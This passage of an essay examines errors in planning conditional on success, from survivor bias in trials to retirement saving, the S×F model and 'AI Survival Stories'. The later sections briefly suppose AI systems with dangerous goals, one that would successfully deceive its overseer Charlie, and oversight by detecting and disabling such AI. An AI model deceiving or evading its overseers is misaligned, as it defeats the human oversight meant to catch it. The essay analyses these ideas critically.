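| Live only if treated | 40% | 600 | Die |
| Live only if untreated | 20% | Die | 800 |
| Die either way | 20% | Die | Die |
| **Average among survivors** | | **700** | **750** |
| **Share who survive** | | **60%** | **40%** |

Patients who would live with or without the treatment gain 200 points from it. The treatment also saves many very sick patients, who score 600, and they lower the average so much that treated survivors score 50 points less than untreated survivors. A doctor who looked only at survivors would wrongly conclude that the treatment makes life worse.

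The same thing can happen with the developer's two plans. Suppose that out of 100 possible futures, both plans succeed in 50, only the slow plan succeeds in another 30, and neither succeeds in the last 20. Where both succeed, the fast plan yields 100 and the slow plan 98. Where only the slow plan succeeds, it yields 50. The slow plan's average given success is then 80, as before. Its apparent disadvantage of 20 comes almost entirely from the 30 extra futures in which it succeeds.

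A planner can avoid this error by comparing both plans in the same futures. *Causal Inference for All* (2026) proposes a similar comparison for trials, with separate estimates for the time when patients would be alive under either treatment and the extra time alive that one treatment provides. Comparing the two plans this way gives a loss of 2 in each of 50 futures and a gain of 50 in each of another 30.

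Doctors can't see which row of Rubin's table a patient belongs to. Rubin reports that, without further assumptions, the trial's results would be consistent with any effect from −200 to +200 on patients who would survive whichever group they were assigned to. He recommends measuring factors that predict survival, such as the patient's initial health, before treatment.

Rubin also objects to scoring death as 0, because people disagree about how death compares with a poor quality of life. His objection is fair when such a score is presented as a medical finding, but anyone choosing a treatment has to make the comparison. In his example, the treatment has the higher expected value unless death is scored above 600, the score of the sickest survivors. A rough judgment of how bad failure is can therefore be enough to make a choice.

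Comparing survivors can sometimes validly measure a treatment's effect even when the treatment kills some patients. Piccininni and Stensrud (2026), in *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms*, give the example of plastic surgery whose only fatal risk is a rare reaction to the anesthetic. If that reaction is unrelated to patients' general health or future happiness, the survivors who had surgery are still similar to those who didn't. Comparing them shows what the surgery would achieve with a safer anesthetic.

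Comparing survivors' average scores doesn't show whether to have an operation. Suppose surgery raises that average from 700 to 750 but kills one patient in ten, and nobody dies without it. If death counts as 0, surgery is worth 675 on average and refusing it is worth 700. Asking whether the choice affects success therefore covers two problems. Survivors under different options may not be comparable, and even when they are, we still have to count the deaths.

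### Missing cases and accumulated assumptions

Asking which failures would be missing works best when someone cites a record. If a company asks its current customers whether its AI agent ever deleted important files, it won't hear from customers who left because the agent did. Recognising that those customers are missing doesn't tell the company how many there were. Wald could estimate the danger to planes because he knew how many had taken off. The company would similarly need a list of former customers.

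The question can also make people too skeptical. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, a long history of survival is evidence of low risk even when nobody could have observed the alternative. A gap in the record is a reason to work out what the record would look like if the risk were high and check whether the actual record differs.

Counting assumptions helps with plans that sound plausible at every step, as long as each probability is estimated as if the earlier assumptions hold. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by Yudkowsky, gives the forecaster Nate Silver as an example of getting this wrong. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. At even odds for each stage, Trump's chance was under 2%. After he had passed four of them, the same method gave him 25%, while prediction markets gave him 74%. A candidate who has passed four stages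 is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his odds at the remaining stages should be higher.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that the market's figure implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention, numbers that can feel overconfident. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, which is to list many ways something could happen and give each a moderate probability, so that the outcome looks almost certain.

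Even if the probabilities are accurate, their product is only the chance that every assumption holds. A plan for which that chance is 10% may be worth following if the alternatives are worse, or if it still does some good when an assumption fails.

### The singularity as a retirement plan

A reader can try the tests on the argument "When AI makes everyone rich, nobody will need savings, so I don't need to save for retirement." A commenter on *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, a 2026 post about making personal plans under the threat of AI, says that "the singularity is my retirement plan" is not a crazy position. The singularity is a period of extremely rapid technological change caused by AI.

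For this argument, success means that AI makes everyone rich before the person retires. Suppose that spending the money now is worth 10 to them whatever happens, and that savings would be worth 50 if they turned out to need them:

| Future | Probability | Value of saving | Value of spending now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes everyone rich | 50% | 0 | 10 |
| AI kills everyone first | 20% | 0 | 10 |
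| The person needs savings | 30% | 50 | 10 |
| **Expected value** | | **15** | **10** |

Adding the failure branch reverses the conclusion only if the branch includes both extinction and less dramatic failures, such as AI progress stalling or the profits going only to shareholders. Someone worried about AI might list extinction as the only alternative to success. Spending then looks better in every outcome listed, so the bad argument passes the test.

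It is a warning sign that halving the chance of success doesn't affect the original argument, which contains no probability. In the table, the effect of halving it depends on where the lost 25 percentage points go. The value of saving stays at 15 if they all go to extinction, but rises to 27.5 if they go to the futures where the person needs savings.

One person's choice to save or spend won't affect how AI turns out, so asking whether the choice affects success doesn't reveal the error. The argument fails the other half of the validity condition, because saving and spending differ in value if success doesn't happen.

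Asking about missing cases doesn't help either, because the argument cites no cases. The question would help if the person pointed to AI employees who never saved and are now rich, because employees whose companies failed are less likely to be in the news.

The argument assumes, at least, that powerful AI arrives before the person retires, that people keep control of it, and that the wealth reaches people who own little. Conditional probabilities of 80%, 75% and 83% multiply to the 50% in the table. Success is therefore far from certain, but whether saving is worthwhile depends on the chance of needing the money, which has to be above 20% in this example.

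The retirement plan can therefore be reasonable for someone who puts that chance at 5%. According to the same comments, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doesn't offer its employees a retirement plan. A former employee thinks this was at first because survivors wouldn't need the money, and later because hardly anyone expected to survive. Either view is a reason not to offer a plan, and both treat a future in which people simply grow old as unlikely.

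### Selling shares and planting trees

*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* is by someone who expects AI to go badly but makes many personal plans for the futures where it doesn't. In 2025, the author and their spouse sold their shares in OpenAI, mainly because they thought that if they are still around to enjoy the money in 2040, the shares will probably have become worthless one way or another.

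Suppose a share sells for $100 today. Humanity has a 50% chance of surviving until 2040, in which case the share will be worth $20 by then. Otherwise, its price will rise to $500 just before a catastrophe. The average of the two prices is $260, but a couple saving for 2040 should sell now, because they can use their savings only if humanity survives, and the share will then be worth $20.

This reasoning meets the validity condition. One couple's sale hardly changes humanity's chance of survival, and if everyone dies, money set aside for 2040 is worth nothing whether they sold or not. The condition would fail if they could sell at $500 and enjoy several good years before the catastrophe. It would also fail if they planned to spend the gains on preventing the catastrophe, since they would then need the money most in the futures they are ignoring.

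The post distinguishes hedging, which prepares for an outcome, from changing the odds of that outcome. A hiker can hedge against rain by taking an umbrella, or reduce the chance of rain by moving the hike to a drier day. The author hedges against AI outcomes and also tries to change their odds, including by joining a protest against the race to build AI.

The author has also planted two avocado trees, sprouted from pits in 2023, which normally take about ten years to bear fruit. Someone choosing between an avocado and a lemon tree that need the same work can reasonably assume they will live to eat the fruit, and pick the one they prefer. But they can't use that assumption to decide whether to plant a tree at all, because they do the work even if they never eat the fruit. If planting takes 5 units of effort and the fruit would be worth 20, planting is worthwhile only if they have more than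 a 25% chance of surviving to eat it.

The author accepts this. He or she writes that people should decide how much to invest in having an impact partly by their overall chance of survival, and admits to playing a lot of video games.

Long projects can be worthwhile even when the chance of survival is fairly low. After working on the atomic bomb, Richard Feynman thought people building bridges in New York were crazy, because he expected everything to be destroyed. Almost forty years later, he was glad they had gone ahead. If a bridge's benefits are ten times its cost, it is worth building as long as it has more than a one in ten chance of lasting long enough to provide them, so the builders could have shared much of Feynman's pessimism and still been right to build.

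### Improving the futures that survive

Some people work on making the future better if humanity survives, which MacAskill and Taylor call trajectory impact. Forethought's model shows when this work can assume survival. It approximates the value of the future as $S \times F$, where $S$ is the probability of surviving this century and $F$ is the expected value of the future given survival, as a share of the best feasible future.

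A researcher choosing between two projects that raise $F$ and do not change $S$ can assume survival and pick the one that raises $F$ more. To compare either project with work on survival, the researcher has to multiply its increase in $F$ by $S$. In one of Forethought's examples, $S$ is 0.95 and $F$ is 0.05. Raising $F$ by one percentage point then adds 0.0095 to the value of the future, 19 times as much as raising $S$ by one point. If $S$ were 0.05, either change would add 0.0005.

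A point of $F$ may also be harder to gain. Suppose someone thinks humanity has a 10% chance of a flourishing future. They might think so because the outcome depends on what people do, or because they are 90% sure that humanity can't flourish and 10% sure that it will whatever people do. In the second case, nobody can do much to change the outcome. Fin Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato estimate in Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) that accounting for this uncertainty makes work on flourishing look about half as promising.

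They also suggest that when several factors multiply, people working on one factor should act as if they are optimistic about the others. Suppose the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and a project would add 10 units of value if humanity survived. The project is worth 9 units in the safer case and 1 in the more dangerous one. Like the people running the vaccine program, the project's designers should therefore plan mainly for the case where survival is likelier. But the project's expected value is 5, so they shouldn't claim 9 when asking for money that could go to something else.

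Cleo Nardo argues that this approach works much less well when survival is unlikely. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, most futures in which it survives will resemble the ones we already expect. If it has a 1% chance, the futures in which it survives probably involve something strange, such as terrorists destroying the data centers or a small group using AI to seize power. The trends and institutions that researchers rely on today may no longer exist in those futures, and whatever saved humanity may also have undone the researchers' work.

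These futures also differ from one another, so the same project can help in some and do harm in others. Nardo's example is a policy that moves power from AI companies to governments. It would probably help if humanity survived because governments were unexpectedly wise, and do harm if it survived because they blundered into a war that stopped AI development. Suppose the first kind of survival has a 3% chance and the second 2%, and the policy adds 10 units of value in the first case and subtracts 10 in the second. Its expected value is 0.1 units. A planner who pictured only wise governments would apply the gain to the full 5% chance of survival and get 0.5.

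Nardo recognizes an exception. If survival depended entirely on one lucky random number in an AI's training, the surviving futures would be quite ordinary apart from that luck. But Nardo expects stranger explanations for survival to be more common, and concludes that people who think survival is unlikely shouldn't focus on flourishing.

The formula $S \times F$ still gives the value of any increase in $F$, but the objection is a reason to expect smaller and less certain increases. The objection is weaker for choices that work out well in many different futures where humanity survives. The couple who sold their OpenAI shares didn't need to know how humanity would survive, because they expected the shares to be nearly worthless in most futures where it did.

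### Describing success in order to reach it

Writers can assume success to work out what people should aim for. *What Success Might Look Like* describes a day in the life of Alice, who runs a company with a superintelligent AI and relies on a copy of it, Bob, to explain the company's work to her. The story is explicitly a target rather than a prediction, and explicitly assumes solutions to various technical and political problems. Readers can use it to list what would have to be true for this future to happen, such as an international institution that sets rules for AI and enough trust between countries that none is planning a war.

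The story isn't evidence that such an arrangement would be safe. One character, Charlie, questions AI systems about their plans, but the author says an AI that intended to deceive him would succeed. Another AI would almost certainly catch it, provided the global system was working. Anyone who cited Charlie's job as a reason to trust superintelligent AI would be treating the story's premise as evidence.

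Survival can also be the starting point for estimating risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), first ask how humanity might survive and then sort the answers into four "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research into it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
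- Oversight: some AI has dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Cappelen and colleagues then estimate the chance that all four stories fail, supposing at each step that the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50% chance, the risk of destruction is $0.5^4$, or about 6%. A pessimist who gives each story a 10% chance puts the risk at about 66%, while an optimist who gives each a 90% chance puts it at 0.01%. The pessimist's estimate of destruction is therefore 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as the ratio between their estimates of survival, which are 34% and 99.99% and so differ by a factor of about three.

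The method uses the survival stories to work out the probability of failure, so it doesn't condition on success. It also makes optimists say what they are relying on. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75% to keep the risk at or below 5%. The result is still vulnerable to the multiple-stage fallacy.

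People can also make the error by choosing a strategy to suit one story. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious AI accident might persuade people to ban dangerous research. In their example, a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030, so nobody sees a need for a ban, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. They want safety advocates to be ready to use accidents to win support for a ban, though they do not say that people should let accidents happen.

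A strategy can make one story more likely and another less likely. Suppose the four stories, in the order above, have chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which gives a risk of doom of 21.6%. Weaker safety rules might raise the chance of a ban from 20% to 30%, because accidents would be more common, but lower the chance of alignment from 50% to 40%. The risk would then rise to 22.7%. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues say that the probability of doom given each strategy may be more relevant to such choices than the overall probability of doom. In the terms of the full formula, the probability of doom given a strategy is $1 - P(S \mid a)$.

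In a commentary on Cappelen and colleagues' paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh praises them for starting from the supposition that powerful AI will destroy humanity and asking what might save it. People normally assume that humanity will survive and ask what might prevent that. She thinks the reversed approach leads to better-justified estimates.

But she doubts that success in one story is enough for survival. Following the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, she distinguishes sudden catastrophes from risks that build up as AI spreads through the economy, government and the military. Banks became steadily more fragile before the financial crisis, until a shock they could once have absorbed made many of them fail. Weaker AI could make society fragile in the same way, even if nobody built an extremely powerful system. If a technical plateau had a 50% chance, and one in ten of those futures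 still ended in this kind of catastrophe, the risk in the example with even odds would rise from about 6% to 11%.

Vredenburgh also questions the hope for a useful accident. The accident would have to be bad enough to prompt a ban but not so bad that it threatened humanity, and a slow loss of resilience might produce no such warning in time. A regulator who kept safety rules weak to get an accident would be using the accident's victims as a means to protect others, which she thinks many moral views forbid. If regulators don't aim for an accident, she concludes, survival by this route is largely a matter of luck.
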